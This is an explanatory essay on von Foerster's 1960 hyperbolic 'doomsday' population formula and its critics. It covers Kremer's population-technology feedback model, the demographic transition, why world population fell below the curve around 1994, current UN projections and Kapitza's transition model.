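In November 1960, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, read in *Time* about von Foerster's article and wrote him a long letter. She argued that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Doctors offered "half safe" methods, she wrote, and a woman who became pregnant had to bear the child. She described a woman who had spent one pregnancy in a wheelchair, had begged for sterilisation afterwards and was now pregnant and in the wheelchair again. She also described a pregnant twelve-year-old whom two teenagers had raped. She herself had two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and was expecting another baby in middle age. She asked von Foerster to help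 change the law.

Her case shows what was wrong with the tax that *Time* had reported. She was pregnant with her third child, so her family would have had to pay it, even though she had no safe way to prevent the pregnancy. She also proposed a different way to lower the birth rate, which was to give women control over their own pregnancies without setting a target.

Von Foerster replied that her letter had touched him deeply and that he agreed with all of it. He said his family had always defended women's rights, and promised to use what influence he had within his "own microscopic radius of action". In a later interview he remembered sitting under his grandmother's desk in Vienna as a child while she and her friends debated feminism. His grandmother had published what MacEachern calls the first European journal on women's liberation.

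MacEachern is rightly cautious and does not claim that this correspondence explains the article. Von Foerster wrote his reply after the article had appeared, to a stranger in distress, and it would have been hard to reply any other way. The reply does show that he was willing to discuss birth control seriously in private, where he had no audience to entertain. It also makes it less likely that he wanted coercion, although he had published a list of coercive measures without objecting to them.

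#### Rocha's recollection

Rocha, who knew von Foerster early in his own career, is the only one of these commentators who reports having asked him about the article. As Rocha remembers it, von Foerster had two aims, both pursued tongue in cheek. He wanted to show that a "stationary" model, presumably one whose rules stay fixed while the world changes, was hopeless, and to persuade people to act on population growth before the planet's limited resources forced them to.

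Von Foerster died in 2002, so Rocha was writing at least 24 years after the conversation, and as an admirer. Rocha's memory of the second aim is still credible because it closely matches the 1960 article, which urges people to control their numbers themselves rather than wait for "an external mechanism". *Time* interpreted the article the same way within weeks of publication. A serious appeal for population control, with a joke for a date, fits the text, the archives and Rocha's recollection better than satire or a parlour trick does.

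Rocha goes further. He thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict the future of a complex system, because such systems adapt and regulate themselves. On this reading, von Foerster meant readers to learn this from the forecast's failure. The idea is consistent with his work on self-organising systems, but the article gives it little support. The engineers offered the close fit to past data as a reason to trust the extrapolation, and wrote of their "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up. They believed that humanity could regulate itself, but did not suggest that it would do so without a deliberate effort.

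## Why would population growth speed up as population rises?

Later authors replaced the 1960 coalition argument with a positive feedback between population and technology. Technology here means everything people know about producing food and staying alive, and it determines how many people the land can support. A larger population contains more inventors, who improve the technology, so the land can then support still more people.

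The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A field that feeds one family can't also feed another, but a better plough takes the same work to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. If one person in a million makes a useful discovery each year, a world of 10 million people gets ten discoveries a year and a world of 100 million gets a hundred, and everyone can use all of them.

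### Two equations

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote the loop as two equations. The equation for population starts from the fact that land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less to output:

Y = A N^α

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If α is 2/3, doubling the number of workers raises output by only 59%, and income per person falls by about a fifth.

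Kremer assumed that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when income is below it. In his simplest version, population adjusts so fast that income never leaves that level. The idea comes from Malthus, and it implies that better technology before industrialisation made populations larger but not significantly richer (Ashraf and Galor 2011, *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*). This fits the broad historical record, since average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years (Jones 1999, *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*).

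With income fixed, the population the land can support is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If α is 2/3, this is the cube of A, so a 26% improvement in technology doubles the population. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, in percentage terms.

The equation for technology is:

dA/dt = g N A

The constant g is the research productivity of one person. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of technology is gN. The growth rate of population is therefore gN / (1 − α), which is proportional to N, and the yearly increase is:

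dN/dt = [g / (1 − α)] N²

Its solution is the simple hyperbola C / (t0 − t), with C equal to (1 − α) / g.

In the hyperbolic village, the first 1,000 people improve their technology by a third of a percent a year. After 50 years, the technology is 26% better and the population has doubled. The next doubling requires another 26% improvement, but at every stage twice as many people are working on it as during the first doubling, so it takes 25 years.

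Growth speeds up in this model only if both assumptions hold. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the village would grow exponentially. If the villagers used better technology to become richer and had no more surviving children than before, the feedback would stop. The technology equation also assumes that each person's yearly contribution is proportional to the existing level of technology, so an average person in a world with ten times the technology has to add ten times as much.

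Kremer was not the first to write down such a loop. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, restates equations that he had published in 1976:

dN/dt = q T^n N

dT/dt = h N^m T

T is technology, and q, h, n and m are constants. In this version, technology directly sets the growth rate of population. The equations lead to the 1960 formula, K / u^k, with k equal to 1/m. Taagepera regards the later models as a simpler form of his own, with n and m both set to 1, and thinks this restriction is unnecessary. He expects m to be 1 if only the number of innovators matters, and larger if contact between them matters too. His fit for the years 400 to 1900 gives an m of about 1.43, which means that doubling the population multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2.7. That would restore some of the role that communication plays in the coalition argument. He also admits that his 1976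 version is weak in having no term for how many people the Earth can support.

### If ideas become harder to find

Early inventors may have made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones to their successors. Kremer allowed for this with a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g N A^φ

The exponent φ sets how existing technology affects the next invention, and in the simple model it is 1. When φ is 0, each person adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, however much people already know. When φ is negative, each person adds less as technology advances.

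When α is 2/3, the population growth rate is proportional to N^(1 − (1 − φ)/3). The table shows this relationship for a village that starts with 1,000 people and a growth rate of 1%.

| φ | One person's yearly contribution when technology doubles | Growth rate at 2,000 people | First doubling | Population in year 100 | Population becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | 2% | 50 years | no finite value | year 100 |
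| 0.5 | rises by 41% | 1.78% | 53 years | 8,590 | year 120 |
| 0 | stays the same | 1.59% | 56 years | 5,200 | year 150 |
| −1 | halves | 1.26% | 62 years | 3,380 | year 300 |
| −2 | falls to a quarter | 1% | 69 years | 2,720 | never |

If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the singularity in this model comes later, but it is prevented only if φ is −2 or lower. The threshold is this low because a small improvement in technology supports many more people. The population and the number of inventors can both double before technology has advanced enough to make the next idea much harder to find.

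The acceleration lasts only while population responds to technology. If the village instead stayed at 1,000 people and φ were 0.5, the growth rate of technology would halve by the time technology had quadrupled. If the village's population grew at a constant 1% a year for reasons unrelated to technology, technology's growth rate would settle at 2% a year.

Kremer used modern growth to estimate φ. He assumed that technology improves by 2% a year and that population in the most research-productive economies grows by 1%, and he required the model to produce a hyperbola in the distant past. This gave a φ of 0.4, with total invention proportional to population to the power 1.2. On these estimates, ideas get harder to find, but larger populations make up for it by being more inventive per person.

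### A million years of population estimates

To test the model, Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its size from one million BCE to 1990. He took the earliest estimates from Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BCE to 1900 mostly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the later ones mainly from the United Nations. These estimates gave him 37 growth rates.

A straight line fitted these data well. The growth rate rose by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and the line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. This slope implies a C of about 191 billion, near the 179 billion that the 1960 paper found for K.

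The acceleration also began long before modern industry. Kremer calculated that population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until year 1, and by 0.073% a year from year 1 to 1600.

The relationship between population size and growth rate can disappear over a few centuries. In Kremer's data, the world had 50 million people in 1000 BCE and grew by 0.139% a year over the next 500 years. Between 200 and 800 CE it had about 200 million and grew by 0.024% a year. The model predicts that a population four times as large will grow four times as fast, but the actual rate was about a sixth of the earlier one. Kremer found that in some of his regressions population lost statistical significance after the Roman Empire began to decline, and again around the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the early seventeenth century. He replied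 that such shocks average out over long periods, and that population stayed significant after 4000 BCE once he gave longer periods more weight.

The early population figures are guesses based on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer argued that random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern he found. If an estimate is too low, a small population appears to grow quickly up to the next estimate, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. He also found a positive relationship between population and growth rate in three other sets of estimates, although these contain only 5, 10 and 18 growth rates.

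Yearly figures for a shorter period give a looser fit. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, found that between 1800 and 1949 the growth rate rose by 0.33 to 0.46 percentage points for each additional billion people. Population accounted for about half of the variation in the growth rate. From 1962 onwards, the growth rate fell as population rose.

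### Regions that the sea cut off

World population totals provide only one history, so Kremer looked for regions with separate histories. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster.

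By 1500 the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

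Kremer also calculated the densities that his simple equation implies, after choosing its constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

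The model's figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. The calculation also needs a constant of 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, more than six times the slope from the world data. With that constant, the population of the Old World would have become infinite in the 1570s. Kremer attributed part of the mismatch to a starting population that may have been too low and to treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to the rest of the Old World.

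The ordering is better evidence than the densities because it doesn't depend on the constant. But the sample is only five, and larger regions have advantages besides more inventors, since they usually have more climates and more wild species that people can domesticate. More specific evidence comes from Tasmania, where people once made bone tools but later lost the ability. This suggests that a very small population may struggle even to preserve what it knows.

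### A curve for world output

Technology has no natural unit, so Kremer could not test his technology equation directly. Korotayev and Malkov replaced technology with something that economic historians have estimated, the surplus per person, S. This is yearly income above the amount that keeps a population constant, which they put at $440 in 1990 international dollars. Their compact model for the years 1 to 1973 is:

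dN/dt = a S N

dS/dt = b N S

A larger surplus lets more people survive, which raises the population growth rate. A larger population has more inventors, so the surplus grows faster. The constants a and b are almost equal when population is measured in millions.

World output is the population, N, multiplied by income per person, 440 + S, where S is the surplus per person. In this model S becomes roughly proportional to N, so the total surplus, S multiplied by N, is roughly proportional to N² and roughly quadruples when population doubles. If population follows C / (t0 − t), the total surplus follows a constant divided by (t0 − t)², which rises more steeply but has the same singularity date.

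Korotayev and Malkov fitted the steeper curve to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of world output. The fitted curve reached infinity on 23 July 2005, which they called an "economic doomsday" to match von Foerster's 1960 prediction. In the model, a single feedback loop drives output and population to infinity on the same date. Their population date was 2014, and the nine-year gap gives a rough idea of how imprecisely the data determine that date.

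They reported that the output curve accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the estimates, but that percentage is a poor measure of how well the curve fits the first millennium. For the year 1, the curve gives an output of about $4.3 billion, while Maddison's estimate is $102.5 billion. This error of about $98 billion hardly affects the percentage because it is tiny compared with the 1973 output of about $16 trillion.

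The compact model avoids this error because it starts from Maddison's figures for the year 1, but the printed value of its constant *a* is probably a mistake. Korotayev and Malkov give a starting population of 230.82 million, a starting surplus of $4.225 and a value for *a* of 0.000011383. With those numbers, their equations reach infinity around the year 1600. If *a* were about a fifth smaller, the singularity would move to about 2005 and the model would give 3.6 billion people in 1973, reasonably close to the actual 3.9 billion.

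The starting surplus is also sensitive to the estimates used. The model subtracts $440 for necessities from an estimated income of $444, leaving $4. Maddison himself put subsistence at $400, which would raise the surplus to $44.

Curves that go back further have less independent evidence behind them. Korotayev and Malkov extend their graph of output to 25,000 BCE using figures from DeLong's *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (1998). DeLong took his population data from Kremer, and one of his two methods infers income before 1820 from population growth. Output calculated that way cannot independently confirm a link between population and income.

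### Does the loop explain the curve?

A close fit cannot identify the cause, because different processes can lead to the same equations. Yakovenko mentions a model of financial bubbles by Fulvio Corsi and Didier Sornette that has the same form, with the price of an asset in place of technology and the money invested in it in place of population. For human population after 1700, Yakovenko replaces technology with fossil fuels. More people extract more fuel, which supports more people. He found that from 1700 to 2000 the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. The positive feedback between fuel and population would work even if people did not become more inventive as their numbers grew, but it depends on a limited stock of fuel.

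Another possibility is that technology improved for reasons unrelated to the number of people. Bystroff, in *World4.5*, defines technology as whatever lowers the death rate or raises the effective birth rate, and assumes that it grows exponentially with time. In his account, the doubling time of population fell from 900 years in 1000 CE to about 35 years in 1963. A growth rate that doubled roughly every 200 years would produce that change without ever making the population infinite. Kremer conceded that an exponential function of the date can replace population in his regressions if it grows at the right speed, but replied that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over the whole period. Bystroff therefore needs to show that technology did, since he assumes its growth without measuring it.

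Kremer ruled out one explanation in which population plays no role. Technology could produce hyperbolic growth by building only on itself if φ were about 4. But then its growth rate would have risen eightfold when technology doubled after the Second World War, which did not happen.

#### One world of inventors?

Another objection is that separated populations did not form one research community. Korotayev and Malkov describe a connected belt across North Africa and Eurasia, which partly answers this. Taagepera adds that ideas did not have to travel quickly. After 400 CE the population took about 1,000 years to double, so an invention only had to reach Eurasia's main centres in appreciably less time than that.

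This answers the objection about distance well, but it leaves the problem of duplication. If people in China and Europe separately invent the same device, their work adds only one invention to the world's total. Kremer's general model allows for duplication, but his estimates require total invention to rise at least roughly in proportion to population. Contact between inventors would have to make up for the duplication, and there was much less contact before modern communications.

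Populous countries have also often lagged in technology. Kremer answered that a country can use inventions from anywhere, so its own population need not determine its progress. His example was Belgium, which was rich because it could use other countries' technology, not because it had invented a lot. He added that poverty may make people less able to invent. With α at 2/3, extra people would slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

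#### Falling death rates

A more direct explanation for the modern speed-up is that death rates fell before birth rates did. Korotayev and Malkov explain that if the death rate falls from 50 to 25 per 1,000 people, life expectancy rises from 20 years to 40, and many more women live through their childbearing years. Across countries with incomes between $440 and $3,500 in 1960, richer populations had lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.63. They count falling death rates as part of the loop because better technology raises incomes and pays for food, sanitation and health care.

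Falling death rates are compatible with the loop, but they don't show that a larger population caused the technology. Kremer's figures suggest that much of the twentieth-century acceleration had another source. From 1930 to 1950 the population rose by 27%, from 1.99 to 2.52 billion. If the growth rate had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 1.08% a year in the 1930s to 1.36% in the 1950s. It actually reached 1.82%, so the increase in population accounts for less than half of the rise. Vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides had spread within a few years to countries that had not invented them.

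Income was also far above subsistence by the early 1960s, when population growth was fastest. World income per person was near $3,000, almost seven times Korotayev and Malkov's subsistence level of $440. Kremer also addressed this, with a fuller model in which population takes time to respond to income. As technology advances faster, population can't keep pace, so incomes rise. Richer families then have fewer children, and population growth slows. The hyperbola becomes an approximation for the long period when technology changed slowly, and the model no longer predicts an infinite population.

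Taagepera calls it "an act of faith" to assume that all the particular causes of growth combine into one smooth effect of technology, but he thinks attributing such a smooth curve to chance also takes faith. The isolated regions are some evidence that larger populations advanced faster, but much weaker evidence that growth was exactly proportional to population. The forecast date depends heavily on whether it was. In the village, when φ is lowered from 1 to −1, growth still accelerates, but the singularity moves from year 100 to year 300.

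## When and why did world population leave the curve?

For about fifteen years after the *Science* article appeared, world population grew faster than the formula predicted, and it stayed above the curve until the early 1990s. The table compares the formula with the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN's regular population estimates and projections. The formula's figures are for the start of each year, and the UN populations are for midyear. The UN growth rates are averages over the ten years centred on each date, which smooths out short disturbances such as the Chinese famine of 1959–61.

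| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, UN (billions) | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

### The growth rate left first

The actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Population kept rising further above the curve at first, because the formula's growth rate was only 1.6% in 1965. The actual rate kept falling and the formula's rose until both were about 1.9% in the mid-1970s. Population was then about an eighth above the curve, its largest lead since 1960. After that the curve rose faster than population, and it caught up around the beginning of 1994, at about 5.6 billion people.

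Published accounts differ on the date. MacEachern, in an article carried by Mapping Ignorance, says that population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, halfway between the 1960 paper and doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead in 1994. Both can be right, because the gap in 1994 was about 1% and estimates for a given year change by that much. Moffett (1994) gave the population that summer as about 5.6 billion, while the UN now puts it nearer 5.7 billion, which is also the formula's figure. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says that the model tracked population closely only until the late 1970s. That date better fits when the growth rate left the curve than when total population did.

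The yearly increase peaked between those two dates. Smil (1998) put the peak at 87 million people a year in the late 1980s, some twenty years after the growth rate had begun to fall. The increase could keep growing during that time because the lower rate applied to a larger population. By 1990 the formula predicted a yearly increase of about 135 million.

World population was ahead of the formula's curve in 1974 and 1987 but had fallen behind it by 2022. It reached 4 billion in 1974, six years before the formula's date of 1980. It reached 5 billion on 11 July 1987, according to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), two years before the formula's date of 1989. The formula gives 2003 for 8 billion, but the UN's date, as reported in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, is 15 November 2022, nineteen years later.

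### Still ahead of schedule in 1987

The doomsday equation therefore seemed to hold for a long time. In July 1975, the mathematician James Serrin published an article in *Science* titled *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* The population figures available at the time were higher than the equation predicted. In September 1976, Keyfitz wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) that world population was just passing 4 billion. The formula gives 3.7 billion for that month.

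Umpleby, von Foerster's former student, returned to the subject in *Science* in September 1987 with *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The world had reached 5 billion two months earlier, about 6% more than the formula gives. In 1990, he published *The Scientific Revolution in Demography*, about the dispute between demographers and natural scientists.

The title of the 1987 article was accurate about total population, but population was already growing more slowly than the formula required, at about 1.8% a year instead of 2.5%. Its 6% lead over the curve would shrink by 0.7 percentage points in the first year and by more in each later year, so the lead would last between six and seven years. Anyone who compared the two growth rates in 1987 could have predicted that population would drop below the curve around 1994.

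Umpleby's position was more reasonable than it looks now because, according to TechSpot, conventional forecasts repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and the hyperbola did better. For example, *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (Frejka, 1973) offered a middle projection in which population levelled off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The world is likely to pass that number before the end of 2028. But Frejka expected growth to slow and stop, and his projection is now far closer to the actual population than the formula is. The formula was wrong about the direction of the growth rate, even though it predicted the total better for two decades.

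### Steady growth would also have left the curve

World population would have left the curve even if birth rates had not fallen. Explanations of the forecast's failure usually begin with that fall, which greatly affects how many people are alive today.

If world population had kept growing at a steady 2% a year after 1975, it would still have fallen below the curve around 1998, only four years later than it did, and would have reached about 11.4 billion on doomsday. The slowdown in growth explains why the actual figure is 8.3 billion instead, but even without it, population would have fallen short of the curve's infinity because growth had stopped accelerating.

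Population growth could not have kept accelerating for long. In the early 1960s the world had about 36 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that birth rate, population would have grown by 3.6% a year even if nobody had died. The formula's growth rate passed 3.6% in 1999. With a more realistic nine deaths per 1,000, growth would have been 2.7% a year, a rate the formula reached in 1990. To stay on the curve after 1990, people would have needed to have more children than they had in the 1960s, and the number would have had to rise every year.

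Falling death rates had produced most of the acceleration in population growth since the Second World War, but they could not do so again. A fall from 35 to 15 deaths per 1,000 people a year adds two percentage points to the annual growth rate. Even if people then stopped dying, the rate would rise by only another 1.5 points.

### The demographic transition

The demographic transition is a fall in death rates followed by a fall in birth rates. An imaginary country starts with 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2% a year and takes about 350 years to double. Cleaner water, vaccines and better food then bring deaths down to 12 per 1,000 over fifty years, while births stay at 40. The growth rate rises to 2.8%, and the doubling time shrinks to 25 years. Over the next fifty years births also fall to 12, and growth stops. The population is then slightly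 more than four times its original size.

A statistician with records from only the first fifty years would see growth speeding up as population rose, much as von Foerster and colleagues did, and would see no sign that births were about to fall.

Countries have gone through the transition at different times and speeds. Death rates in Europe fell gradually from the eighteenth century onwards, and birth rates had followed in most of the continent by 1900. In much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, death rates fell within a few decades around the middle of the twentieth century. As a result, the gap between births and deaths was widest in much of the world at the same time, which produced the growth peak of the 1960s. By 1987, sub-Saharan Africa was growing by 3% a year, about twice as fast as the rest of the world.

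The total fertility rate has fallen from about 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 now, according to James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had them at that year's rate for women of that age.

Researchers have proposed several causes, including the fall in child deaths. Parents who expect two of their six children to die may have six in order to raise four, and they need fewer births once most children survive. This explains why birth rates fall after death rates do, but not why couples now want two surviving children instead of four.

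Schooling and income may explain why couples want fewer children. Women who stay in school longer tend to marry later and can earn more, so they lose more income when they take time away from paid work. Children also become more expensive when they go to school instead of working on the farm. Kremer's fuller model relies on this kind of change, with richer families choosing to have fewer children. Contraception, by contrast, allows couples to stop at the number they want.

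It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because schooling, incomes, clinics and child survival have usually improved together. A 2020 dispute over the causes concerned projections by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, which were well below the UN's and based on women's education and access to contraception. An article carried by the Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere (MAHB, 2020) welcomed the attention to both factors but objected that IHME had left out the promotion of family planning. It argued that active programmes had lowered fertility more effectively than anything else, and that a model without them would lead governments to spend money on less effective measures.

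Each side has some evidence. Fertility in much of Europe fell before modern contraceptives existed, so couples who want small families can have them without modern methods. But China's fertility fell by more than half in the 1970s, while the country was still poor and the government was campaigning for later marriage and fewer births. Rising incomes can't explain a fall that fast. The two positions also overlap, because a family-planning programme works best where women already want fewer children.

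Fertility fell first and furthest in rich countries, where food was plentiful, so food shortages do not explain the slowdown well. The engineers were right to reject famine as the thing that would stop growth. The physicist Sergei Kapitza later also rejected shortages as the cause and tied the slowdown to the length of a human life.

### An exceptional period

In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall revisited the forecast in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, a short commentary in *Science*. Rocha credits him with drawing attention back to a neglected model and covering its early successes as well as its failure, but complains that he missed the joke.

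TechSpot's report attributes the forecast's failure to conditions that did not last. The link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, fertility in developed countries was below replacement, and the demographic transition was speeding up in the developing world. The engineers had extrapolated from a period when death rates had fallen but birth rates had not. Because their date rested mainly on data from the most recent centuries, this unusual period strongly influenced it.

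The newer data also affect Kremer's long-run test. At 8.2 billion people, the line he fitted would give a growth rate of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate. TechSpot reports that adding UN figures up to 2023 weakens the positive relationship between population and growth. The added figures cover only a few decades out of a million years, but they strongly influence the regression line because their populations are by far the largest.

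Kremer's relationship may still have held for part of the period, even though the average relationship across all the data is weaker. If growth rose with population until the 1960s and fell as population rose afterwards, a single line through all the data describes neither period. The pooled result does rule out the 1960 forecast's assumption that one rule would hold at every population size. Two worlds with the same technology and population can have very different growth rates if their people want different numbers of children, but the formula gives both the same rate.

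### What the UN now projects

The United Nations (2024) projected that world population would grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly to about 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN Population Division still listed this edition of its projections as the latest in late October 2026. In 2024, one in four people already lived in a country whose population had peaked.

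Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the same edition, gives 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026 and a growth rate of 0.83%. The rate should drop to 0.5% by 2046, and population should pass 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion around 2058. In 1977 Keyfitz calculated that growth at the then-current rate would produce about 15 billion people by 2050, so world population is now well below that exponential path and also below the hyperbola.

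The total fertility rate in the 2024 edition is about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below the replacement level of 2.1, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). James reports that the UN expects global fertility to fall below replacement around 2050. Population would keep growing for more than thirty years after that, until today's large young generations grow old.

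IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports some researchers' view that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, for the first time in history. The UN's date is about 2050, but a small difference in the yearly decline in fertility is enough to explain the gap. If fertility was between 2.2 and 2.3 in 2024 and falls by 0.05 a year, it drops below the replacement level of 2.1 within about four years. If it falls by 0.006 a year, that takes about twenty-five years.

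It is hard to tell whether world fertility is above or below the replacement level. Many poorer countries do not register all births, so estimates of their recent fertility rely on surveys and censuses that appear years late. The replacement level also varies by country, from about 2.1 births per woman where nearly all girls survive to adulthood to higher values where more of them die young or where parents have many more boys than girls. For the whole world it is probably nearer 2.2 than 2.1, which would put current fertility very close to replacement.

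The UN has lowered its recent population projections, which makes an early peak more plausible. Its 2019 edition projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100 that was still growing, according to Voronoi. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* attributes the earlier peak to lower fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China.

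According to Smil, UN demographers in 1994 cut their expected growth rate for the first half of the 1990s from 1.73% to 1.57%, then reported in a later edition that it had been 1.48%. The formula's rate for the same years was about 2.9%. The demographers, who had underestimated growth in the 1960s, were now overestimating it, though by far less than the formula did.

A lower path is possible. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, describes a scenario in which population peaks at 8.9 billion by 2053. Not all long-range demographic forecasts have been poor. A 1987 article marking the day world population reached 5 billion forecast that growth would stop in about a hundred years, which is within a few years of the UN's projected peak in the mid-2080s. The article appeared a month before Umpleby reported that the world was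 still ahead of the doomsday schedule.

### Did people become the regulator?

The world's birth rate has fallen by about as much as von Foerster and colleagues wanted from their "peoplo-stat", a device for balancing births and deaths. But there are still about 16 births a year for every 1,000 people and only eight deaths, partly because people live longer. With today's life expectancy of about 73 years, a constant population needs fewer than 14 births per 1,000, compared with 20 in von Foerster and colleagues' example.

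Some governments did try to control population growth, somewhat as the engineers had proposed. India carried out millions of sterilisations in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure, and China restricted most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015. These measures caused great suffering, but they can't account for the worldwide decline in fertility. Most of China's decline came before the one-child rule, and births also fell steeply in countries such as Brazil and Thailand that never imposed a limit.

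In 1994, the year population dropped below the curve, governments at a UN conference in Cairo endorsed nearly the opposite of a peoplo-stat. According to the United Nations, their programme affirmed the right of couples and individuals to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when, and to have the information and means to do so. This is close to what the woman from Nova Scotia had asked von Foerster for in 1960.

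People did control their numbers, but mostly one family at a time and without aiming at any total. Rocha sees this as the self-regulation of a complex system, which he takes to have been von Foerster's point. The process is only partly like a thermostat, which has a setting and turns the heater back on when the room gets too cold. Couples who decide against a third child are not responding to the world's population, and they have no reason to change their minds when it starts to shrink.

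So far, there is little sign that fertility stabilizes at the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman. In many countries it fell to that level and kept falling. Some demographers think that low fertility sustains itself, because people who grow up among small families come to see them as normal. If so, this feedback pushes fertility further below replacement. AP reports that the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, even though the Chinese government now encourages births.

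Governments elsewhere have also begun trying to raise birth rates. DeGeurin writes that the Trump administration in the United States has offered tax incentives to new families, the reverse of the taxes on the engineers' list, and considered medals for women who have six or more children. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is almost 30% smaller than the one before, and a population without immigration eventually halves about every two generations. With birth rates that low, a working peoplo-stat would have to raise them, which few governments have managed to do for long.

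## How did Sergei Kapitza replace the singularity with a transition?

Sergei Kapitza (1928–2012), a Russian physicist at the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow, kept the hyperbola for the past but changed its equation so that population levels off instead of becoming infinite. In *Paradoxes of Growth* (2017), a translation that spells his name Kapitsa, he traces his interest in population to the Club of Rome and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss the dangers of nuclear war. *A mathematical model for global population growth* (Kapitza, 1992) presented a first version of the model, with a ceiling of 15 billion people. The version that later authors usually discuss appeared in a Russian physics journal in 1996.

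Kapitza called his model a phenomenological theory, which in physics means one that describes a whole system without deriving its behaviour from its parts. He gives the example of a gas, which temperature and pressure describe well although nobody follows the individual molecules. Total population is the only quantity that changes in his model. The model leaves out births, deaths, ages and countries, and it can ignore migration because nobody migrates from the Earth.

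Kapitza thought the causes of growth were too entangled for the demographers' method of adding up births and deaths, and that a birth rate itself only summarized many causes. His approach met resistance. Korotayev and Malkov mention that a social scientist titled an article on the model "Demographic Adventures of a Physicist".

### The cutoff

On a simple hyperbola, N = C / u, the yearly increase is:

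dN/dt = C / u²

This is 100 times larger with ten years left than with 100 years left, and it becomes infinite at t0. Physicists have a similar problem with the electric field of a point charge, which becomes infinite at zero distance, and they avoid it by giving the charge a small radius. Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-up and After*, a report to the Club of Rome, cites this as a precedent and admits that mathematicians often object to such ad hoc fixes. His own fix was to add the square of a fixed number of years, w:

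dN/dt = C / (u² + w²)

The constant w is the transition width. When the time left is ten times w, the cutoff lowers the yearly increase by 1%. When the time left equals w, the increase is half what the hyperbola gives. At t0 the increase is C / w², which is large but finite. After t0, u is negative but u² is positive, so the yearly increase falls as gradually as it rose.

Kapitza chose a limit measured in years because he expected hyperbolic growth to break down once the time left before the singularity was about as short as a human life. A hyperbola has no time scale of its own, since a doubling can take a thousand years or a day, but the length of a life sets one for people.

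Adding up the yearly increases from the distant past onwards gives the population:

N = (C / w) arccot(u / w)

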